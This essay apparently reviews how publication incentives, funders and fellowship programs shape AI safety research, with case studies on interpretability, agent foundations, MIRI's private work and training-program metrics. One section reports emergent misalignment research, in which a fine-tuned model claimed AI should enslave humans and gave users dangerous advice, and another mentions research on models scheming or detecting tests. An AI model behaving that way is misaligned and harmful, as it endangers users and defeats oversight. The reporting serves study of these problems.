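Ren and colleagues also call alignment theory a counterproductive guide for safety research and say that empirical measurement should replace it. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that verbal arguments are poor at predicting which benchmarks will correlate with capability. If the field followed their broader advice, researchers would have even less room to study questions that nobody can yet measure.

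### Two communities studying the insides of language models

Mechanistic interpretability grew quickly, with very little help from conferences at the start. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) explains that the name has at least four meanings. The strictest covers research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network, such as the components that let a language model predict "B" after "ABABA" by finding an earlier "A" and attending to what followed it. Others use the name for any study of a model's internals, for work by members of one community, or for all interpretability research.

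Chris Olah first used the term "mechanistic interpretability" publicly in 2020, when he and other OpenAI researchers were studying image classifiers. He wanted to distinguish their work from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classifier's decision. Some of the group moved to Anthropic and in 2021 turned to language models. Researchers in natural language processing had been looking inside neural networks since at least 2016. They struggled at first to find an audience, but by 2018 they had a popular workshop, and in 2020 the field's main conference gave the subject its own track.

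The newcomers often came from outside language research, or outside machine learning altogether, and arguments about existential risk had drawn many of them in. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some alignment researchers argued against publishing at all because the findings might help people build dangerous systems. Conference rewards therefore cannot have started this line of research.

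When the newcomers began to publish at conferences, established researchers complained that they were reinventing old methods. Yonatan Belinkov, who helped found the 2018 workshop, said one paper ignored about five years of relevant work. But according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many established researchers then adopted the word "mechanistic" for their own research. Students wanted to work on the subject, and funders connected with effective altruism were paying for it.

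This is close to the reverse of Skade's complaint, because students and money from the safety community attracted academics to a safety topic. Some of those academics only renamed their existing work. Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the older community and rely partly on social media posts about events that were barely two years old. Their account is good evidence that the two groups resented each other, but weaker evidence about why particular people adopted the term.

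The 2026 dataset records only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, whereas Saphra and Wiegreffe write that charities have given millions. The dataset's creator estimates that the topic gets 37 times as many preprints per grant dollar as the field's average. But the dataset covers just 79 grants and puts broad ones in other categories. It also leaves out the salaries that Anthropic and Google DeepMind pay, and it lists a $50 million investment in the interpretability company Goodfire separately from grants. Grant totals are therefore a poor measure of what interpretability researchers can earn.

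Company preferences may matter more. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and helped write *Safetywashing*, has called the surge of interest in interpretability misguided and attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers", according to the publication Transformer. A forum writer suspected that AI companies like interpretability because looking inside a model helps them find inefficiencies. The writer cited a team that built a faster alternative to a core part of language models and credited interpretability tests with guiding its design. One example can't show how much interpretability research companies support for this reason.

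### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Much of the work on mechanistic interpretability after 2023 used sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) as a long list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a concept a person would recognize. Promising results from Anthropic prompted many more papers.

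In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team reported testing sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations. The team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It posted the results informally because it did not consider them a good fit for a paper.

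That may not reflect the bias against negative results that Karl's team described, because conferences accepted similar findings. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (ICML 2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues matched several apparent successes of sparse autoencoders with simpler methods. A year later, ICML accepted *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which reports that three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the known true features in artificial data. Both papers report negative results about a popular existing method, the kind that Karl's team thought reviewers would like better.

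The team made its larger change in late 2025. It had hoped to reverse-engineer models completely, but its leader, Neel Nanda, had already told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July that he no longer expected to achieve this. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team said it would now work directly on problems that matter for a safe transition to AGI and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for a safety goal. It advised researchers to try the simplest methods first and design new ones only if those fail. Researchers could still follow their curiosity, but the team advised them to limit the time they spend and finish by validating their findings on a proxy task.

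*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes an Anthropic study of whether a Claude model could detect that it was being tested. In that study, simple steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations, worked better than more complicated techniques.

Nanda's team gave technical reasons for the change, and its members' salaries don't depend on conference decisions. The change is consistent with people trying an ambitious plan, learning that it was not working and adjusting. From a series of comparisons between interpretability and simple methods, one alignment researcher concluded that solving a task is weaker evidence for a complicated method than it seemed if a simple method can also solve it. The researcher also concluded that interpretability beats simple methods on fewer tasks than people thought, which makes the whole direction less important.

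But the team's new standard also resembles what conference reviewers already ask for, a better result than existing methods on a measurable task. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the standard will crowd out understanding, because interpretability researchers do the extra work of looking inside the model and then have to compete with methods that skip it. On this view, the surviving work will be whatever beats those methods, whether or not it explains anything. Its example is a recent technique that turns activations into readable text. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced the text, and the text may describe thoughts the model never had.

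This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor problem inside a company, with a proxy task in place of a bonus. Abolishing conferences would not solve it. The change does harm if researchers would otherwise have reached a deeper understanding, but the poor results with sparse autoencoders are some evidence that they were not close to one.

### Agent foundations and the shrinking share of theory

Agent foundations had dedicated donors and a dedicated institution, but no comparable route into companies or universities. In 2013, MIRI turned from public outreach to mathematical research on agents, and in 2024 it moved from research to communications and policy. The dataset has almost no other events on agent foundations after 2021. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had studied broad questions about humanity's long-term risks since 2005, also closed in 2024.

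The dataset groups agent foundations with strategy, forecasting and research on how AI could learn human values. Excluding grants, this group made up six of the nine events in 2005–2013 (67%) and about five of the 82 in 2024–2026 (6%). Events of this kind became more common per year, but their share fell because the number of other events grew far more.

The way the creator collected events also exaggerates the trend. The creator ran several extra searches of primary sources for recent years. New organizations came from an analysis of the field's growth, while technical milestones for 2024 and 2025 came from an existing survey of technical safety research, so a theoretical paper from those years had to appear in the survey to be included. Almost every early event is the founding of an organization, while later ones include papers, laws and summits. A third of the events since 2024 concern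 governance, but leaving those out raises the share of theory and strategy only to about 9%. The creator warns that event counts reflect how much the search collected and recommends preprints and money as better guides to real activity.

Agent foundations received more grant money per preprint than the field's average. Part of the difference comes from vocabulary, because the term is newer than the research and hardly appears on arXiv before 2024. The difference also suggests that donors were willing to fund theory that rarely appeared in the usual publication channels.

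The creator thinks agent foundations stopped growing because abstract theory no longer convinced donors once large language models were producing most of the progress, but labels all such causal claims as interpretation. If that is right, conferences did not end the growth, though they may have made the field fragile. A topic with university posts has professors who train students in it, so it can survive when a donor loses interest. Few agent foundations researchers could have won such posts, because the field had so few papers at the big conferences.

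A technical reason is also plausible. Researchers may have decided that theorems about idealized agents are of too little use in understanding trained neural networks. Whether the change looks like neglect or a field correcting itself depends on whether one agrees with that judgment, and the dates and counts are consistent with both views.

### A misalignment finding that reached *Nature*

Mainstream venues sometimes accept work on a central alignment worry, that training could give a model harmful aims nobody intended. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o model on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then said that AI should enslave humans and gave users dangerous advice. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original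 model never did.

The team compared this model with three others. One was trained on secure code, another was trained to comply with harmful requests, and the third was trained on the same flawed code, but in examples where the user had asked for the flaws, for instance to teach a security class. None became broadly misaligned in the same way, so the team suspects that the intention a model infers behind the flawed code matters more than the code itself.

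The researchers discovered emergent misalignment by accident, while testing whether models can describe behavior they have learned, so they can't have chosen it for its chances of being accepted at a conference. They came largely from the dedicated safety community. Several worked at the nonprofits Truthful AI and the Center on Long-Term Risk or at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Tan was a fellow in MATS.

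The paper appeared at an ICLR 2025 workshop, and in July ICML made it a spotlight poster and gave it a talk. The team had submitted a follow-up with new experiments to *Nature* in April 2025, which the journal accepted in November and published in January 2026. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect after training on sequences containing many numbers with negative associations, such as 666, and in models that had received no earlier alignment training. With the newer GPT-4.1 model, the rate of misaligned answers rose to about 50%. Other groups built on the finding, and ICLR accepted one of their papers, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reports that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored a model's alignment.

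Reviewers disagreed about the paper. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* released, one referee called the phenomenon surprising and concerning and recommended acceptance. Another found the work "original, but of questionable significance", doubted that anyone would train a real product on insecure code, and objected to the word "emergent" as hype. This referee asked for a deeper explanation of the effect, tests in other domains and possible defenses. After a round of revision, the same referee still had "substantial reservations", mainly because earlier research had found a single internal direction that controls whether a model refuses requests. The referee argued that disturbing this direction in training could undo safety behavior everywhere, which would make the result unsurprising.

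The published article gives evidence against that explanation. The models trained to write insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, while the models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. The article still uses the term "emergent misalignment", though its title does not.

The case shows that reviewers can accept work on misalignment, but it is consistent with the narrower claim that they want a demonstration. The researchers had an existing model, a surprising percentage and clean comparisons, which a purely conceptual argument lacks. Even so, one referee would not change their mind unless the team offered a practical defense, and a researcher with a more preliminary finding might have given up.

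### Inferring causes from a few histories

The history of a research line is most useful for ruling out causes, because a reward that arrived after the line took off cannot have started it. It is much less useful for dividing credit among causes that arrived together. Within a few months, ChatGPT gave companies a reason to hire alignment researchers, students a system to experiment on and reviewers a familiar subject, and the history of RLHF is not enough to determine each change's share of the credit.

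Official explanations for a change also tend to leave out career concerns. A team that drops a method will usually say it performed badly, which may be true even if its members also worried about their reputations. Private messages, rejected proposals and abandoned drafts would help show whether such concerns played a part, but outsiders seldom see them.

The choice of cases causes a bigger problem, because only research lines that became visible leave a record to follow. Suppose researchers start 40 lines of safety research, 20 easy to publish and 20 hard, and ten of the easy lines and two of the hard ones become well known. A historian who studies those 12 will find that most were easy to publish, but will learn nothing about the 18 hard lines that disappeared, which are the cases the complaint about publication incentives depends on. Their ideas may have been bad, or the people working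 on them may have failed to find jobs.

The emergent misalignment example has the opposite bias: people know about it because it succeeded. It shows that such a paper can be accepted, but not how many comparable findings reviewers rejected or researchers never submitted.

For a fairer history, researchers would choose cases before knowing how they ended. They could follow every problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* from 2016 to the present, including any that people no longer mention. Two readers could separately judge the cause of each change from the same documents, and their disagreements would show where the record is too thin to support a conclusion. Even then, the sample would omit any question considered too vague to include in the paper.

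## Funders and training programs that count publications

Donors and training programs can decide what counts as success without deferring to conference reviewers, and many exist because people were worried about catastrophe. Several still advertise papers and citations, and at least one has scored applicants on their publication records.

### What training programs report

MATS describes its results much as a university department would. In 2025 it told applicants that its researchers had coauthored more than 115 arXiv papers, with over 5,200 citations and an organization-wide h-index of 32. By January 2026 it claimed more than 160 papers, 7,800 citations and an h-index of 40. The *Summer 2022* page on its website lists citation counts beside fellows' work, including 18 for a piece about strange words that made a GPT model misbehave.

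An organization's h-index almost never falls. It rises as old papers gather citations, even if the latest fellows publish nothing.

MATS also reports that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and that about 10% have co-founded organizations or research teams, including Apollo Research. An earlier report, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, used a broad definition of publishing and found that 68% of alumni had published alignment work during or since the program, most often as a LessWrong post. In a 2025 survey, MATS asked separately about papers at top-tier conferences. Of the 106 alumni in its table, about a third had such a paper and nearly two thirds had published something.

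SPAR pairs newcomers with mentors for part-time, remote, three-month projects. According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, most projects lead to published papers or preprints. In one year, SPAR gave out $7,000 in prizes for the best posters and talks. In its call for spring 2026, when it offered more than 130 projects, SPAR promised "concrete work that serves as a strong signal for future opportunities".

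Other programs mainly count jobs. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited the published claims of 17 programs, including ARENA and the Anthropic Fellows Program. The figures below for LASR Labs, Talos and BlueDot Impact come from her audit.

| Program | Measure | Reported result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Papers and citations | 160+ papers, 7,800+ citations, h-index of 40 | January 2026 |
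| MATS | Jobs and new organizations | About 80% of alumni in safety or security, about 10% co-founders | January 2026 |
| SPAR | Papers | "Most projects" lead to a paper or preprint | Undated |
| LASR Labs | Jobs | 90% of alumni have gone on to work in safety or security | Audited 2026 |
| Talos Fellowship | Jobs | 58 of 83 alumni (70%) | Audited 2026 |
| BlueDot Impact | Jobs | 25% of graduates in "impactful roles" within six months | Audited 2026 |
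| AI Safety Camp | New researchers | 5–10% of participants | 2024 |

AI Safety Camp, which forms teams of newcomers around a mentor for a few weeks, paid for an outside assessment. In Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin reasoned that such a short program contributes mainly by bringing in researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, so they counted people. They disclosed that Arb's directors were alumni of the camp.

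The organizers' fundraising post, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, put the cost at roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. That edition had 130 participants, so the assessment's estimate implies 7 to 13 new researchers at a total cost of about $160,000 to $195,000. That total fits Thomas-Walters's range of $60,000 to $300,000 for the camp's annual budget.

Critics judged the camp by its papers anyway. One pointed out that all but two of the papers on its fundraising page dated from 2021 or earlier. Someone replied that the page listed only eight papers, too few to show a decline, and that paper production did not seem to track how well the program worked. A defender of the camp wanted to use papers only as a sanity check after the fact and to count forum posts as well, and pointed to a list of about 50 research outputs.

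### Who gets into MATS

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120 received offers. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that a language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell short. For the empirical track, a composite score then weighted research skills at 50%, technical ability at 35% and soft skills at 15%. About 600 people advanced, and mentors ranked the ones who applied to them.

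The formula had no separate term for concern about catastrophic risk. It multiplied the research score by 0.6 for applicants whose experience was far from their chosen topics, while applicants with directly relevant experience kept their full score. Mentors could still use their rankings to favor applicants who cared about catastrophic risk.

*What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that applicants to two earlier MATS cohorts were scored on publication record, AI safety motivation, research independence, and technical execution. Mentors then rated the fellows they had worked with on skill and "mission alignment". So MATS has looked for both publications and commitment to safety. In an undated forum comment, Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, described the ideal applicant as someone with research experience and strong motivation to reduce global catastrophic risk. In its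 call for the winter 2027 cohort, MATS invites technical researchers with no background in machine learning and says it looks for talent that traditional pipelines might miss.

In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, staff found that the publication score contributed more to predicting later publication than any other single feature for those two cohorts. The samples were small, and the staff tested their predictions on the same people they had used to make them, which tends to make predictions look more accurate than they are. But if people who arrive with papers are more likely to leave with papers, the total partly reflects whom MATS admitted. Thomas-Walters makes the same point about jobs. In MATS's survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have entered the field without help.

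### Goodhart's law in a fellowship

Goodhart observed in the 1970s that long-standing statistical relationships in British monetary policy tended to break down once the government relied on them to steer the economy. Fellowships that aim for papers can have the same problem, because papers are only a stand-in for progress on safety.

Suppose each fellow's publication score is the sum of two independent parts, the fellow's real contribution to safety and the publishability of the topic, and both parts vary equally between fellows. A funder that picks the top tenth by score gets fellows whose contributions average 1.24 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.75 if it could see contributions directly, so the score is imperfect but useful.

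Suppose that some fellows learn about the score and choose topics for their publishability, while others carry on as before. If publishability then varies twice as much between fellows, the top tenth average only 0.78. Even though nobody cheated, the score is more than a third less useful as a guide.

MATS has some data on how closely publication tracks its other measures. Fellows write a research plan during the program, and reviewers grade it. In MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, staff compared these grades with what fellows published afterward. (The initials stand for the scholar or final research plan.)

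| Cohort | Fellows | Correlation of plan grade with having a publication | Correlation of plan grade with number of publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 76 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| 8 | 100 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| 9 | 87 | +0.04 | +0.04 |

The staff called these correlations "modest but generally positive", which is too favorable because the figures for one cohort in three are negative. With 263 fellows, the data are consistent with a true correlation from about −0.1 to +0.15. If the correlation is 0.03, picking the top tenth by publication would raise the average plan grade by only about 0.05 standard deviations.

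One explanation from MATS is that the newest grading scheme measures something like "AI risk reduction" rather than skill at carrying out research. If so, a count of papers would be of little use for identifying which fellows had the best plans for reducing risk. But the grades may be poor. They also agreed less with mentors' evaluations over time, with correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 over the three cohorts. Everyone in the sample had passed a demanding selection, which makes any correlation look weaker than it would among all applicants. Cohort 9 had also had only about six months to publish.

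### What fits into ten weeks

Even fellows who aren't trying to publish have to finish a project in the time available. The autumn 2026 MATS program lasts ten weeks, from September 28 to December 4, though MATS has run 12-week rounds before and will again in January. If fellows spend the first week settling in and the last writing up, they have eight weeks for research.

Suppose a fellow can choose between a fast project, with a 15% chance of a result in any given week, and a slow one, with a 1.5% chance but results worth 15 times as much. The slow project has 1.5 times the expected value per week. Over eight weeks, however, the fast project has a 73% chance of producing at least one result, and the slow project has only an 11% chance. A fellow who needs a result to show an employer by then would be taking a large risk by choosing the slow project. With 50 weeks, its chance of producing a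 result rises to 53%, which makes it a much less risky choice.

This pressure would exist even without conferences. In Wentworth's story, Bob kept his funding by producing small, tangible results. Conferences add deadlines. SPAR's spring 2026 round ended on May 16, ten days after the NeurIPS deadline for full papers, so participants who wanted to submit had about 11 weeks of part-time work before the deadline. The next winter MATS program will end on April 10, about a month before the NeurIPS deadline if the conference keeps the same schedule.

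A paper often comes out too late to help a fellow get their next job. According to the MATS tracker, 12 of 87 people (14%) in cohort 9 had a publication about six months after the program, compared with 26 of 42 (62%) in a cohort that had about two years to publish. Fellows who apply for work soon after the program therefore have to rely on other evidence, such as a mentor's reference, which 21 alumni in the 2025 survey named as a benefit of MATS.

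Mentors limit what fellows can study even before the program's schedule does. Kidd has said that mentors are the program's main clients. They volunteer their time, choose their own fellows and do not want to work with anyone else. A fellow who wants to study agent foundations therefore needs a volunteer mentor in that field. MATS adds some mentors for variety each round, and it uses fellows' outcomes and feedback to choose mentors for later rounds. Kidd did not specify which outcomes. If papers weigh heavily among them, mentors with slow research agendas would tend to disappear from the program, and this effect would not show up in any individual fellow's choices.

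MATS gives some fellows more time by offering an extension, with $7,680 a month for living costs and housing and $8,000 a month for computing. The extension helps with slow projects only if fellows can get it before they have results. MATS also has tracks on policy, theory and, since autumn 2026, founding organizations, where fellows can succeed without writing a machine learning paper.

### What grantmakers ask for

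Grantmakers pay for most of these programs, so their standards can spread to all of them. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving, has investigated the impact of MATS in detail several times, according to Kidd, but has not published the results, so outsiders can't tell how much weight it gives to papers. Thomas-Walters quotes Coefficient Giving as saying that its career grantees monitor their outcomes in many different ways and that Coefficient Giving might help set clearer standards. A shared standard would make programs easier to compare. If it were crude, it would also worsen the problem Goodhart's law describes, because every program would aim at the same number.

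Grantmakers can also reward relevance to catastrophe directly, by deciding which questions to fund. When Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, requested technical safety proposals in 2025, it listed 21 research areas, including experiments on models that pretend to be aligned. Applicants first submitted an expression of interest of only 300 words. Researchers whose topics were listed had much less need for a conference's approval to show that those topics mattered.

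Public funders often report only what they spent. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, announced $2.4 million for 12 projects in 2025, an average of $200,000 each. These figures don't measure what the projects achieved, which will take time to learn.

Alignment researchers disagree about whether public money would make publication incentives worse. One argued on a forum that politicians cannot judge alignment research and would defer to experts the field considered respectable. The standards of the typical researcher would then decide who got funded, and useless projects might grow to 90% of the field. The researcher said cancer research can progress despite a lot of weak work because clinical trials eventually show which treatments help, but alignment has no equivalent test. This researcher preferred no funding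 to public funding, and thought private donors understood the problem well enough to pick better projects.

Another participant, who had talked to funders, doubted that last claim. In this person's experience, AI safety grantmakers mostly decide on superficial markers and seldom look closely at technical details. Universities, by comparison, give many bright people the time and security to follow their own judgment. A third person pointed to France, which has many secure research posts and has won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, the top prize in mathematics. The first researcher would presumably reply, as another commenter did, that anyone with the training can check a proof, but not whether it has anything to do with reality.

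### Academics judge the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

In 2016 Open Philanthropy was considering a large grant to MIRI, whose agent foundations research had few counterparts in universities. Open Philanthropy's staff found the work unusually hard to evaluate, so they commissioned reviews of MIRI's recent papers from their technical advisors and a group of outside academics.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on its agenda and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research it could support. It compared the output under review to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. Despite what it called strong reservations, it gave MIRI $500,000, after considering a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

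In September 2016 MIRI published a paper on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The following year Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had reviewed that work very positively.

The reviewers in this case read the papers instead of just counting them, and Open Philanthropy considered the quality of the papers separately from whether the agenda could reduce risk. Academics are well placed to judge the first. On the second, some of Open Philanthropy's own advisors thought that versions of the agenda could be valuable. The case is poor evidence that academics reject theoretical safety work out of prejudice, since a strong theoretical result won one of them over. But few funders can arrange this much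 expert reading for every small grant, and a training program with 2,200 applicants certainly can't.

Funders who can't read every paper can still decide how much weight to give a long publication list. *Top 10 in 10 pubs evaluation report* covers a change at Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, which now asks grant applicants for their ten best publications from the past ten years. The council wanted to reward quality over quantity, treat people at different career stages more fairly and save reviewers' time. A rule like this reduces the advantage of publishing often, but it doesn't help researchers on topics where even one good paper is hard to publish.

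### In defense of counting papers

Papers are easier for outsiders to check than most other evidence of impact. In the 2025 MATS survey, 39 of the 53 respondents from cohorts 6 and 7 (74%) said they had published since the program. The tracker, which lists actual papers, shows a publication for 113 of the 148 alumni of those cohorts (76%), so the survey seems reliable on this point even though alumni chose whether to answer it. In an older survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but nobody can check that figure against a list of papers.

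Papers also help newcomers get hired. In the older MATS report, 38% of alumni said the program had given them "legible career capital", and 49% said it had improved their research or technical skills. When alumni named benefits in 2025, 32 mentioned skills, 30 mentioned a stronger résumé and 24 mentioned professional connections. Employers also save time, since they can learn something about a person from a published paper or a place in a selective program before the interview.

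If funders stopped counting papers, one likely substitute would be personal acquaintance. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants to his team, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to take on someone he already knew. With others, he had to start vetting from scratch. Many safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have close friends, colleagues or partners at the AI companies, and donors belong to the same social circles. A researcher in Lagos or Lima with no such friends can still post a good paper, so ignoring papers may be less fair to that researcher than counting them.

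Expert impressions of people are also unreliable. Thomas-Walters describes a senior researcher who compared early and later ratings of 60 junior safety researchers. The average rating hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two strongest performers had initially seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

Programs can also check evidence other than papers. MATS has tried a test of research taste. Among the applicants who took it, the test was about as good as the composite score at predicting which ones mentors would rank. Some applicants cheated and scored highly, but mentors rarely ranked them. This suggests that any score will attract people who game it, and that human review catches at least some of them.

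### Criticism and the programs' answers

None of the 17 programs that Thomas-Walters audited had published a study comparing its participants with similar people who did not take part. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had announced in advance what it would count as success. Yet the programs have nearly everything such a comparison requires, because they score applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details. She proposed comparing applicants who scored just above the admission cutoff with those just below it. The main outcome would be full-time work on AI safety 18 months later, with publication as a secondary outcome.

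Kidd answered that MATS exists mainly to speed people up. In the older survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. He opposed choosing fellows by lottery, because the best mentors might waste a summer on weaker people when AGI could be only a few years away. He also thought the most important outcome, reducing existential risk, cannot be observed in the near term. Short-term proxies might be badly misleading, he argued, and people in the field still disagree about whether RLHF was good or bad for safety.

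That last argument counts against citation totals at least as much as against Thomas-Walters's study. If early measures can mislead, so can an h-index of 40. Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be better than an internal evaluation, but said people with the strategic knowledge needed were hard to hire. Thomas-Walters pointed out that her design used past records, so no mentor would have to take a fellow they had not chosen.

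Researchers could also test whether programs change what people study by comparing the topics that admitted and narrowly rejected applicants are working on 18 months later. If 80% of admitted applicants and 60% of rejected ones had full-time safety jobs, about 80 people in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a ten-point gap would take nearly 300 in each, so several programs would have to pool their records.

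An organizer of another program, ML4Good, doubted that such a comparison would capture what matters. The organizer said ML4Good might take 15 people mainly for the best three, who often achieve more than the other 12 together, and that no rejected applicant is comparable to those three. Thomas-Walters replied that such strong people would probably have reached the field without help. ML4Good published an impact assessment the day before it joined the discussion, and said her post had nudged it to do so.

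Other critics think programs produce too many researchers of any kind. *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised* argues that most programs select and train people for research, while the field is short of people who can run organizations or argue its case in public. Thomas-Walters cites a review of talent shortages by Weronika Żurek, who estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programs in 2026 and considers senior mentors and grantmakers scarcer than junior researchers.

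If she is right, fellows will face more competition for each job, and employers will have more reason to sort them by something they can assess quickly. In the earlier model of a hiring rule, requiring one more paper further reduced the share of researchers working on less publishable topics. Even programs that measured themselves entirely by the jobs their fellows get could therefore push fellows toward publishable topics by graduating more people than the field can hire.

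## Safety research done outside the publication system

Conference papers matter less on the alignment forums, at nonprofits and at AI companies than in universities. If the rewards for publishing them pull safety researchers toward certain topics, the topics studied in those places should differ from the ones studied in universities. The comparison is rough, because each place has its own rewards and attracts different people.

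### The dispute over writing conference papers

Krueger, the Montreal professor, thinks safety researchers outside academia lose a lot by not writing for machine learning conferences. In the conversations that led to his 2023 post, he argued that strangers might have valuable expertise and that machine learning researchers were becoming more interested in safety as AI improved. The safety researchers' reluctance led him to propose, half-jokingly, tying their funding to legible outputs.

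He also offered a cynical explanation, that not publishing puts a "moat" around research. Anyone who wants to work on the topic has to talk to the person who started it, and nobody more skilled criticizes the work or makes it obsolete.

Other participants doubted this. Anyone can read a forum post for free, and posts are often easier to follow than papers. Staying out of journals also makes it easier for someone else to take an idea and get the credit. One participant thought it more likely that publishing really does take too much effort, or that people exaggerate the effort because formatting papers and dealing with reviewers is boring. Krueger answered that he was describing an effect and not necessarily a motive. People who avoid conferences avoid competition, and more competition would give them a reason to write for academics, or at least to write more clearly.

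The most detailed objection came from an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience and had published no peer-reviewed alignment papers in two years of full-time work. This researcher distinguished figuring things out, explaining them to people worried about existential risk, and explaining them to the machine learning community. The researcher thought the third was worth doing, but said safety researchers in computer science departments already did it constantly. For some projects, the researcher argued, getting results into a conference would halve the work done on the other two, or cut it by much more if it affected the choice of what to work on. The researcher drew an analogy to climate modelers, who should spend most of their time improving climate models with other modelers, in their own jargon.

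If writing for conferences halves a researcher's output, it is worthwhile only if it at least doubles the value of each remaining result. A preprint that takes a tenth of the researcher's time has to add only about 11% to that value. So both sides of the exchange liked preprints, which make an idea citable without the work of going through review.

Posting a preprint also takes work. Participants disagreed about whether arXiv's moderators welcome forum posts, and one thought a post was probably a poor fit unless more than 100 hours of research had gone into it. Someone who had turned two forum projects into preprints said that both needed significant rewriting and expansion, but that the effort was clearly worthwhile.

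That person also argued that authors miscalculate when deciding whether to publish, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a paper takes its author four weeks and brings the author two weeks' worth of benefit, but saves ten strangers a week each. The author will sensibly not write it, and the field will lose a net eight weeks. On this view, funders have a reason to reward publication even when researchers correctly judge that it isn't worth their own time.

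The neuroscience-minded researcher claimed to reach more neuroscientists through blog posts and conversations than through papers, and was sometimes the first outsider other than a referee to read a paper closely. The defender of publishing replied that few people in the community were that proactive. If both are right, conference papers would be most useful to researchers who are bad at finding an audience any other way.

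### What the forums reward

Forum writers don't need reviewers' approval, but they do want other people's respect. One commenter predicted that they would invent terminology, use mathematics to impress, compete to set new research directions, rely on philosophical insight without experiments, and seek the approval of alignment insiders. Most of these incentives favor conceptual work, while conferences favor measurable results. A forum writer can win respect by explaining why a promising plan must fail, without running any experiments.

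The same commenter expected the forums to have many of the same failings as machine learning papers. Approval from insiders also does little to correct mistakes they share. An outsider in Krueger's thread complained that people on the forums discussed "semiotic physics", which apparently applies the mathematics of complex dynamics to language models, as though nobody had thought of the idea before.

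A paper quoted in Transformer warns that research on scheming could repeat the failures of scientists who tried to teach language to apes about 50 years ago. Most claims of rogue behavior come from a small, overlapping set of researchers in a tight-knit community that has long argued that AGI could arrive soon. People who hold that view may read too much into ambiguous behavior. The paper treats the risk as serious and calls for stronger evidence for that reason.

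This complaint is about how researchers study scheming, and it does not imply that they should study something else. It suggests that outside review would be especially useful for scheming research, because so few papers at the big conferences cover the topic. Even reviewers who know nothing about scheming could notice a missing control group.

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked about the movement's mistakes. Eight called it too insular, but only two of them specifically wanted more contact with academia. Others wanted better relations with AI ethics researchers, more attention to the social sciences, or less jargon.

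Nine of the 17 thought the field had relied too much on abstract theoretical arguments, which is nearly the opposite of Skade's complaint. Evan Hubinger defended the older theoretical research, saying that nobody then had capable general-purpose models to experiment on, but he now thinks the best work is all empirical. He therefore attributes the field's move toward experiments to better models, without citing pressure from conferences.

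McLean chose interviewees partly for their diversity of opinion, so the counts don't show how common these views are. Several participants criticized MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available for an interview.

### MIRI's private research

MIRI went furthest in giving up publication, and came close to being the separate community that Wentworth wants. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, an outside assessment, described MIRI's mathematics as work that academics were unlikely to produce. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) pointed readers to an explanation of its decision to "default to nondisclosure on new results".

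MIRI's executive director, Soares (2018), wrote in *2018 Update* that MIRI would not distribute the technical details of its new research anytime soon, and that he was not putting much time into papers. MIRI was looking for a new foundation for optimization, designed from the start to be transparent. It would replace gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that trains nearly all modern AI. MIRI wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians, and built software to test its intuitions.

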